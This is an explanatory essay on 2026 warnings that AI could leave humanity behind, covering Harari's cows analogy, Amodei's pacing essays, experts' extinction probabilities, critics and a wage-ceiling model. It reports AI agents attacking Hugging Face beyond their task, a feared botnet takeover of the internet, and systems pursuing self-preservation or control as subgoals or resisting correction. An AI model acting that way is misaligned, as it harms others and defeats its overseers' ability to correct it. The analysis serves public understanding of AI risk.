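# Industrialists' warnings that AI could leave humanity behind: what they claim and how to assess them

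## What it means to say that AI could leave humanity behind

People who build, finance or study artificial intelligence (AI) have warned, more and more often in 2026, that it could leave humanity behind. Some run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others are investors, scientists or former employees. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bill Gates among the prominent figures who have voiced such fears, some more mildly than others, and called for slower development.

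Industrialists who give these warnings mean different things by "left behind." A speaker may mean that some countries will profit from AI and others will not, that machines will do most paid work, that institutions will stop answering to people, or that AI systems will turn against people who cannot stop them. Many of the speakers earn money from the technology they warn about, so listeners wonder whether they are sincere as well as whether they are right.

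### Harsh Goenka, Yuval Noah Harari and the cows

On 20 October 2026 the Indian news agency IANS reported that Harsh Goenka, an industrialist who chairs the RPG Group, had shared a video about the future of AI. In it Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, says, "We are the cows of the future." According to the headline, Goenka shared the warning, but a person can share a video without agreeing with it. IANS doesn't quote any sentence of Goenka's own, so he may agree with Harari or may just have thought the clip was worth watching.

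The clip came from an interview with Daniel Stach on Czech Television. Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports that the interviewer suggested people could become "the cows of the future", and Harari agreed and repeated it as a plain statement. He had made the comparison more tentatively before. Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying on the podcast *The Rest Is Politics*, "In 10 years, we could be the cows." The historian's claim later reached India with an industrialist's name attached.

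Harari is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on medieval crusaders until his first-year course in world history grew into *Sapiens*, according to Lidovky.cz's *Globální celebrita i sekulární prorok. Do Prahy míří Yuval Noah Harari*. The Czech paper counts him among the historians who sign lucrative book contracts and have become something like prophets. He speaks from his own field when he explains how institutions gave people power, but he is a well-read outsider on what AI systems will be able to do in 2036 or 2046. Goenka's post adds no evidence on either point.

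The broadcaster's news channel, ČT24, reports Harari's argument in *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*. He says individual people are not much stronger or cleverer than other animals, but took over the planet by building bureaucracies (banks, courts, states, religions) that let millions of strangers cooperate. AI suits such systems better than people do, because an AI banker can remember every transaction a bank ever made and no human banker can. He argues that AI will therefore take over the bureaucracies and build financial and legal systems too elaborate for people to follow. A cow can see the farmer but does not know about the bank transfer that changes its owner, and Harari thinks that in ten or twenty years people will be in the same position with the systems that run their lives.

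The history in this argument is better supported than the forecast. Harari says people will lose control of finance just as they lost control of chess, but at chess they lost only their superiority. They still write the rules, run the tournaments and decide whether engines may play. Hardly anyone understands the bond market now, either, but a citizen, unlike a cow, can appeal, sue, vote or move her money. The warning becomes serious if AI takes those means of objecting away. HotNews.ro's *Yuval Noah Harari* repeats an example he gave in an earlier interview of how that might start. A bank turns down a loan, the applicant asks why, and nobody can explain the algorithm's decision. That leaves the applicant with little basis for an appeal.

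Harari is less definite about the timing than about the argument. He gave ten years on the podcast and ten or twenty on Czech Television. *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură*, a Romanian article on his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reports that he gave five, ten or twenty years there. He does not think the outcome is inevitable. He wants developers to slow down, and governments to spend more on safety and ban AI from posing as human.

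### Four readings of "left behind"

On the same visit to Prague Harari touched on four quite different ways in which AI could leave people behind.

One meaning is unequal access, where some people or countries gain from AI and the rest fall behind. iDNES.cz's *Do Prahy dorazil slavný intelektuál Harari. Předpovídá budoucnost s AI* describes a lecture in which Harari spoke of American and Chinese "AI empires". He said a country such as the Czech Republic could become a vassal of one of them, build its own infrastructure (which he considers nearly impossible), or act through the European Union.

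Economic redundancy means that people can no longer earn a living from most work because machines do it more cheaply. Harari told Stach that the West worries about migrants from poor countries, but that the dangerous newcomers are "AI migrants", which really do take people's jobs.

The comparison with cows fits a third reading, loss of influence, which some writers call disempowerment. In this reading, institutions gradually stop depending on people, answering to them or being understood by them. This could happen without physical harm to anyone, and daily life might go on much as before.

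Leaving humanity behind can mean loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and cannot be stopped. The extreme case is extinction. Harari used a different animal to illustrate this in his lecture, comparing people to a chicken, which a human being can kill whether or not it understands why.

Warnings about loss of control use the term "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A chess engine does not qualify because it excels in only one. Superintelligence need not resemble human thought. Harari points out that aeroplanes do not fly like birds, and that in many respects they fly better.

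One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones, and so on. If each generation also takes less time to arrive than the last, progress speeds up even without more human researchers. Basu writes that AI models can already build more advanced AI "with little human involvement". Harari wants governments to ban recursive self-improvement that has no human input or oversight. The difference between little and no involvement matters because as long as some step in the loop requires a person, that person can slow or stop it.

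Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers mostly cannot write those aims directly into a model, so they train it on examples and rewards. A model that behaves well in training may have learned a different aim that produces the same behaviour there. People can notice and correct this error in a weak system, but a superintelligent one might be able to prevent the correction. A 2026 essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, concludes that survival probably depends on international cooperation to restrict AI that can outthink people until alignment catches up.

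P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, whom Basu describes as Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years comes to a little more than 1 percent a year. The figure is a measure of Hubinger's own belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, as an engineer would for pump failures. Two people's figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event and period. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship as doom, or who looks ahead to 2100, can give a higher number than Hubinger without being more pessimistic.

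The four readings differ on the points that matter most for deciding how to act. The speeds below are rough, and people who hold the same reading disagree about them.

| Reading | Who loses | How fast | Can people undo it? | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | People and countries without AI, or with it on bad terms | Years to decades | Often, if latecomers can buy, copy or share the technology | Widening gaps in income, computing power and bargaining position |
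| Economic redundancy | People who live by wages, in rich countries too | Years to decades, occupation by occupation | Partly, through taxes and transfers, while voters can still win them | Falling employment or pay across most occupations, with no new work to take up the slack |
| Loss of influence | Nearly everyone, in time including officials and owners | Probably decades, with no clear turning point | Less and less, as people lose the knowledge and leverage to do it | Decisions that nobody can explain or overturn; institutions that no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers |
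| Loss of control | Everyone | Possibly very fast, once systems are capable enough | Not in the extreme case | Systems that evade instructions or oversight, in tests or outside them |

A finding can therefore support one reading and leave the others where they were. Weak hiring of young programmers bears on redundancy; it tells nobody whether an AI system would resist an attempt to switch it off. For loss of control there is the further trouble that a good record proves little. Basu borrows Bertrand Russell's chicken, which grew used to a friendly pat every morning until the day the farmer wrung its neck. (People, he adds, can change their behaviour, which the chicken could not.)

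The remedies also conflict. People who fear unequal access want AI to spread quickly and cheaply, while people who fear loss of control want to slow it down and might well prefer that fewer people had the most capable systems. That preference alarms anyone who thinks as Basu does. He finds rogue machines less realistic than a future in which a handful of very rich people use AI to run a global police state, where the AI obeys its owners and almost everybody else has lost their influence.

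### Unequal access as prophecy and as sales pitch

Dex Hunter-Torricke's early 2026 essay, *Another Future is Possible*, describes an extreme version of unequal access. Hunter-Torricke ran communications at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and earlier worked for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He writes that the world is heading for "economic speciation" by mid-century, as though rich and poor were becoming two species. An elite with AI-augmented abilities and longer lives would exist alongside a global majority whose economic prospects, health care and political power had been "permanently curtailed".

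He reaches this conclusion by arguing that AI will make workers redundant. Because AI substitutes for cognitive work at every level, he says, displaced workers have no related occupation to move into. Labour costs fall, profits rise, the workers' share of output shrinks, and no automatic mechanism spreads the gains. He argues that the advantage of countries that lead in automation compounds over time, while poorer countries lose the knowledge economy that was supposed to lift them and have to accept whatever terms the owners of AI set.

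Some of Hunter-Torricke's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He cites the head of the International Monetary Fund as warning that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are vulnerable to displacement. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* applies the same estimate to jobs "exposed to AI disruption", and an exposed job may change without disappearing. His example of compounding is China, which makes more than 70 percent of the world's electric vehicles and has overtaken the European Union as the largest car exporter. But China started behind Europe's carmakers, which makes it a poor example for the view that leads become permanent. He also calls the choices that lead to disaster "still largely reversible", with roughly ten years left to make better ones.

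He has described how gaps could widen, but they would become permanent only if something stopped the laggards from catching up. Harari said in his Prague lecture that a few centres can control data and computing power in a way that no earlier empire could control land, which might be such a barrier. That is an empirical claim, and neither man establishes whether it is true.

Hunter-Torricke left the industry in October 2025. The essay announces his new non-profit, the Center for Tomorrow, which takes no money from big technology companies, and his author's note mentions a forthcoming book. The non-profit and the book give him a modest stake, smaller than George Osborne's.

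In February 2026 governments and companies met in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the organisers deliberately shifted the focus from existential risk to economic development. Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told leaders there that a country which fails to adopt AI risks becoming "a weaker nation, a poorer nation". He now heads OpenAI for Countries, a job that UKTN's *Former chancellor joins OpenAI to oversee international projects* (2025) describes as spreading AI technology and infrastructure internationally. Osborne, too, was warning that people could be left behind, but the danger he described was failing to adopt AI, which his employer sells.

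In Hunter-Torricke's view, the same purchase could start the dependence he fears. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an account of the summit, likewise divides those present into "the haves and the rest of us", and recommends open-source AI, which countries can build and inspect together instead of renting it from a few companies. Mozilla makes open-source software, so it too was recommending the kind of product it makes. All of them may be right that a gap is opening. Whether adoption closes it depends on the price, who owns the data centres and whether the supplier can cut off a customer. In City AM's report of his warning, Osborne addresses none of these.

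### Is it true, and does the speaker believe it?

Osborne's job explains why he gave the warning, but it doesn't settle whether countries without AI will be poorer. Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the speaker believes it, so there are four possible combinations. Older, settled cases illustrate these better, because nobody yet knows how most of the warnings about AI will turn out.

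Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed seal could cost lives. He believed his warning, and it proved right when *Challenger* broke apart six months later. The biologist Paul Ehrlich also believed his own warning when he wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never came. In the 2000s, dishonest firms sold "scareware", programs promoted by pop-up messages claiming that a scan had found viruses on the user's computer. No real scan had taken place, and the sellers neither knew nor cared whether the computer was infected, but many computers did have viruses, and for their users the warning about viruses was true.

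A user who concluded that the computer was clean because the seller was a crook would have made a mistake. *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) similarly argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing calls to slow down, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Ehrlich's kind of error doesn't require dishonesty. A sincere person can misjudge a trend, know too little, or spend years among colleagues who all expect the same thing. Hubinger's statement that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone addresses whether they are sincere, but judging whether they are right requires other evidence.

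Motive does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing a warning. A statement counts as evidence for a claim only so far as the speaker would be likelier to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. In the usual notation,

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(warning given | claim true) ÷ P(warning given | claim false).

If Osborne would urge governments to adopt AI in either case, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and his speech neither raises nor lowers the odds. The same test applies to Hubinger, who has worked at Anthropic, another company that sells AI. It also applies to honest people who are in no position to know. Harari would probably say the same things about the 2040s however they turn out. The ratio is far from 1 when the speaker has seen something the audience has not and would have kept quiet if it had looked harmless. Boisjoly was in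 that position because he had seen the scorched seals from earlier flights.

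## What executives and scientists have said, and what they asked for

In his memo of July 1985, Boisjoly named the part that could fail, described what would follow, and asked for a team to work on it immediately. Few warnings about AI are this detailed. Some speakers give a probability but don't explain it, others give reasons but no date, and a few don't ask for anything. Warnings with so little detail are hard to prove wrong and give governments little to act on.

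### Warnings from 1863 to 2023

In June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people spent more of their lives tending machines every year. He wrote that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly, but he feared that people would lose influence, much as Harari does in his example of cows. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he was a satirist and later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

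The mathematician Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not call for any action. In a BBC talk the same year, he said the danger would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

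In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves, so the damage from one accident or malicious act could spread until nobody could stop it. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, even though this went against his own industry's interests.

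In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line alongside similar statements from other company heads. Altman described a machine that would wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, out of indifference rather than hatred. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate work on such machines.

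Elon Musk proposed a different remedy in February 2017, when he told an audience in Dubai that people would have to merge with machines or become irrelevant, because computers exchange information vastly faster than a person can type. News of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, came out the next month, and anyone who accepted his argument had a reason to want its product.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or particular measure, so people who disagreed about all of those could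 sign it. It is therefore good evidence that the worry was common among them, but not of much else.

### Dario Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei explains his concerns at far greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears around 2027 and works many times faster than everyone else. He says AI this powerful could be one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer. He worries about what such a country would want, terrorists or dictators using it, mass unemployment, concentrated wealth, and the shock of so much change at once.

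Amodei deliberately gives a loose account of how people could lose control of AI. He expects training to produce many kinds of strange behaviour, and worries that some of it will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals. He is more worried about this than about the argument, made by some pessimists, that training on many different tasks must teach a capable system to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks this mistakes a vague argument for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out wrong. He denies that disaster is inevitable, and calls the odds of avoiding it "good".

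In January he asked for little, saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such legislation would require frontier developers to be open about their safety practices. He wrote that anything much stronger would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

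In June, Amodei showed his impatience with politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, although the attack was not part of their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions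 of dollars of damage.

He wants each frontier developer to host permanent outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals do. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would meanwhile seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

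Anthropic's CEO wants to slow AI development, not stop it. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs limits on sales of advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These policies would give Anthropic more time to be careful and protect it from cheaper competitors. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

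In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit the embedded evaluators, and the law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first and partly because he believes safe AI is possible. He adds a large promise in a parenthesis, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but gives no test for when it would apply.

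### Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Wang

Altman and Musk backed the September essay on the day it came out. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and reshared his own warning from 2023. In the posts that Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) quotes, neither man adds a reason or an estimate.

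Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position in August. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Zuckerberg found it "surprising" to hear AI developers so "filled with doom", and could not understand why anyone who believed AI would end most jobs would rush to build it. He sees a danger in a few people controlling superintelligence, and his remedy is to deliver it to everyone, which is also Meta's business plan.

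His own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then gave a stark warning. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote on 22 November. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap quotes his conclusion that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang's post does not distinguish the danger of a system escaping control from the separate danger of a society handing over its decisions.

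Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Wang argues that if AI can do that, it is no longer limited by intelligence. He says AI research is much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will soon automate it, improve themselves, and speed up other fields until people can no longer follow.

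On 23 November, Giella described the proof as unchecked, but Free Press Journal reports that it has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians think it is almost certainly valid. Even a valid proof supports only part of Wang's argument. Mathematicians can confirm a proof by reading it, but AI researchers have to run experiments, which take time and computing power no matter how clever the researcher is. Wang himself lists experimentation among the things models still lack.

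His request is vague. He says the whole industry should take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", but he doesn't say which actions or, as Free Press Journal points out, whether Meta is on that path. He was more specific in a follow-up the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) prints. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted every lab to devote most of its computing power to serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement. Meta, with its billions of users, could probably adapt to such a rule more easily than some of its rivals.

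Musk also posted on 22 November that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine progress outruns human understanding. Musk gave no reason and asked for nothing. The post may not have been a warning, since he was also advertising how much superintelligence SpaceX would use.

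### Employees, scientists and their probabilities

In July 2026, before Amodei's September essay, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). They were asking for the means to slow down, so someone who thinks a slowdown unnecessary today could still have signed. An unofficial copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 267 withheld their names, presumably because they thought signing could hurt them. CBS News later put the total above 1,300.

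Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in September, the day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest. He also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to have one. That statement is more informative than his estimate, because as the company's alignment science lead he is very well placed to know whether there is a plan, but has no such advantage in judging what will happen without one. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and that he later called the risk from today's models low. The post, as CBS News quotes it, includes no request.

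OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that the time "calls for extreme caution" because AI can become dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He added that the more things it surpasses them at, the harder it becomes to tell how capable it is.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives the example of an AI system ordered to reduce carbon dioxide (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he says, while a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. But he thinks another danger remains, because a capable system will work out subgoals, such as keeping itself running or taking control, that help it finish whatever task it has. He thinks a voluntary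 slowdown is better than nothing and wants independent evaluators backed by government, somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. In September he said Congress may have only a year left to act.

Bengio also warned in October 2025 that machines much smarter than people, with "their own preservation goals", would be like a competitor to humanity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). He expected major risks in five to ten years, perhaps sooner. He wants independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety methods. He has also raised $30 million for LawZero, a non-profit building a "non-agentic" AI to help keep those companies' systems safe.

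Bengio also argues that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If he is right, nobody needs to settle whether the true figure is 10 percent or 30. But he considers only the risk of going ahead. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, would say that people also die because of delay.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, gives the highest figure of the group. He told the NDTV World Summit in 2026 that advanced AI had roughly a one-in-three chance of causing extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he based the number on intuition and experience, not a formal model. His reason is that developers train AI systems without fully understanding the resulting priorities, then let them act on their own. He asks for independent auditors, mandatory incident reporting, and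 licences for the largest training runs, but would leave smaller developers free to carry on. He says he left DeepMind over a deal with the Pentagon that he believed broke the company's commitments.

Other figures seem to be in the same range. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, and Scher and colleagues quote 20 percent from Bengio in 2023 and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. But the speakers are estimating different outcomes. Hubinger means extinction by about 2036. Amodei meant that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome people could survive. Turner's one in three includes futures in which civilisation is wrecked but humanity survives, so his figure for extinction alone could be lower than Hubinger's.

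Amodei now objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. That's true, but a forecaster can also estimate how well developers and governments are likely to choose.

| Speaker and date | Reading | Probability, date or condition | Reason offered | Stake | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
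| Bengio, October 2025 | Loss of control | Major risks in 5–10 years; even 1% is too much | Machines with goals of self-preservation | Founded LawZero | Independent checks on companies |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Loss of control, economic redundancy, misuse by people | If powerful AI arrives, perhaps in 1–2 years | Training has unpredictable results | Heads Anthropic | Transparency laws and limited rules |
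| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Mainly loss of control | None | AI development is becoming automatic | Jobs at AI companies | International work on tools for pacing |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% within a decade | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Works at Anthropic | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control | Takeover of the internet possible in 6–12 months | AI speeds up AI research; the attack on Hugging Face | Heads Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares | Embedded evaluators and a coordinated slowdown |
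| Hinton, September 2026 | Loss of control, up to extinction | 10–20% in an earlier estimate; perhaps a year left to legislate | Systems derive harmful subgoals | Left Google in 2023 | Independent evaluators backed by government |
| Turner, 2026 | Extinction or wrecked civilisation | About one in three, undated | Developers don't understand what training produces | Left Google DeepMind | Auditors, incident reports, licences |
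| Wang, November 2026 | Loss of control and loss of influence | The next year matters greatly | AI will soon automate AI research | Runs Meta Superintelligence Labs | A different path for the industry |

A speaker's estimate of the risk doesn't reliably indicate how strict a remedy they want. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That is less than a third of Turner's figure, yet they want a much stricter remedy. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a worldwide agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The ban would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1,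 which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

### People who reject the warnings, and people who welcome successors

Vishal Sikka, who once ran the Indian software company Infosys and has since founded an AI company, dismissed the idea of AI ending humanity as "nonsense" in September 2026. He said of the people in "elite frontier labs" who give the warnings, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is" (Business Today, *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'*, 2026). Several of them have published their reasoning at length, and his remark does not address it.

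Yann LeCun does answer it. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S." In his view, the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence itself, and engineers can build machines around goals and limits they choose. This is a good reply to stories about power-hungry machines, but a weaker one to Hinton, who describes a system that has no such urge and takes control only because that helps it finish its task. LeCun also believes that today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. His company is working on a different design, so he too stands to gain if people believe him.

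Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He has also accused large AI companies of encouraging the fear for commercial reasons. The Mars comparison works only while the danger is remote. It is much less convincing in a year when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, although a break-in is still far less serious than extinction.

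Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier developers depend on. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, and singled out the forecast that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. In January 2026 he argued that talk of doom frightens people away from the investments that would make AI safer. Even if Huang is right on both points, AI could still pose a risk of extinction.

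Some people accept much of the forecast and don't mind it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the method of training AI by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession by digital or augmented beings is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop the research. He also argued that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people could take pride in such successors as they would in their children. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Page defended digital life as the desirable next step in evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for putting human beings first. Page doesn't seem to have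 published his own account.

The disagreement with Sutton is partly about values, and no benchmark or incident could settle that part. His claim that nobody can stop the research is about facts, and Amodei, Turner, and Scher and colleagues all propose ways to disprove it.

### Who changed position, and when

Hinton changed his mind in 2023 about how soon machines would become cleverer than people. He left Google that May and said he no longer thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio began warning publicly at about the same time, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

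Musk signed it too, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Scher and colleagues report that he explained this by saying the race would go on without him. He has called AI a danger to civilisation for more than a decade, but his remedies have included merging with machines, pausing, competing and, since September 2026, Amodei's slowdown.

Altman's requests have moved back and forth. He wanted regulation in 2015, and in May 2023 he proposed to the Senate an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. By September 2026 he supported pacing the development of frontier AI.

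Amodei's change of position is the best documented because he explained it. He wrote in September that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He attributes his change of position to new facts, which fits what he wrote in January about waiting for stronger evidence. But he didn't specify then what evidence would be enough, so readers can't tell whether he set that standard before or after events met it. The essays also don't rule out the possibility that the coming share sale influenced him.

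That difficulty is general, because hardly any of these speakers say what would make them admit a mistake. Amodei's botnet warning is one of the few with a date, but even it lacks a resolution criterion, meaning an observable fact that would decide whether it came true. He says a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet by September 2027. If no swarm does so, he can say that one could have, or that pacing prevented it. A better version would name a test, such as whether agents could seize a given share of the machines in a sealed copy of a large network. The embedded evaluators he proposes could run that test.

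The people who reject the warnings are no more exact. When Ng compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars in 2015, he didn't say what would make him start to worry. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories at least named a condition, though consensus may take a long time if it has to include both LeCun and Hinton, who disagree about the danger.

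## The economic argument: why human work could stop paying

LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether machines might turn on people, but even obedient machines could make human workers economically redundant. Economists have modeled the redundancy that Amodei and Hunter-Torricke fear, and the models give fairly definite conditions under which wages would or would not hold up.

History supports the optimists. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. Machines took over some tasks and people found new ones, such as digital media marketing. Pessimists answer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can, would be able to do the new tasks too.

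### The ceiling on pay

A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant adds up figures, reads contracts and calms nervous clients, and a machine may be able to do one of these long before the others. Once a machine can do a task, the employer has two prices to compare. Let w be the wage for an hour of human work, c the amount of computing needed to do the same work, and r the price of one unit of computing. Replacing the hour then costs c × r. If w is higher than that, employers save money by switching to machines, and they will go on switching until wages come down or computing becomes dearer. So, in the long run,

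w ≤ c × r

The wage can exceed the ceiling for a while, because firms need time to change how they work. It can also be far below the ceiling if many people compete for the same job. For physical work, r must include energy and the use of a robot as well as computing. A worker who can do several tasks will try to move to the one that takes the most computing to automate, since the ceiling is highest there.

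An invented town shows how the ceiling can drop below the cost of living while the town gets richer. Its people work a total of 100 hours a day on a fixed amount of land. Whether people or machines do the work, daily output in dollars is 600 × √(hours of work), so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Replacing an hour of human work takes ten units of computing (c = 10), and people need to earn $12 an hour to live.

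| Price of computing (r) | Ceiling (c × r) | Hours worked, people + machines | Wage per hour | Daily output | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $80 | 100 + 0 | $30 | $6,000 | 50% |
| $1.50 | $15 | 100 + 300 | $15 | $12,000 | 12.5% |
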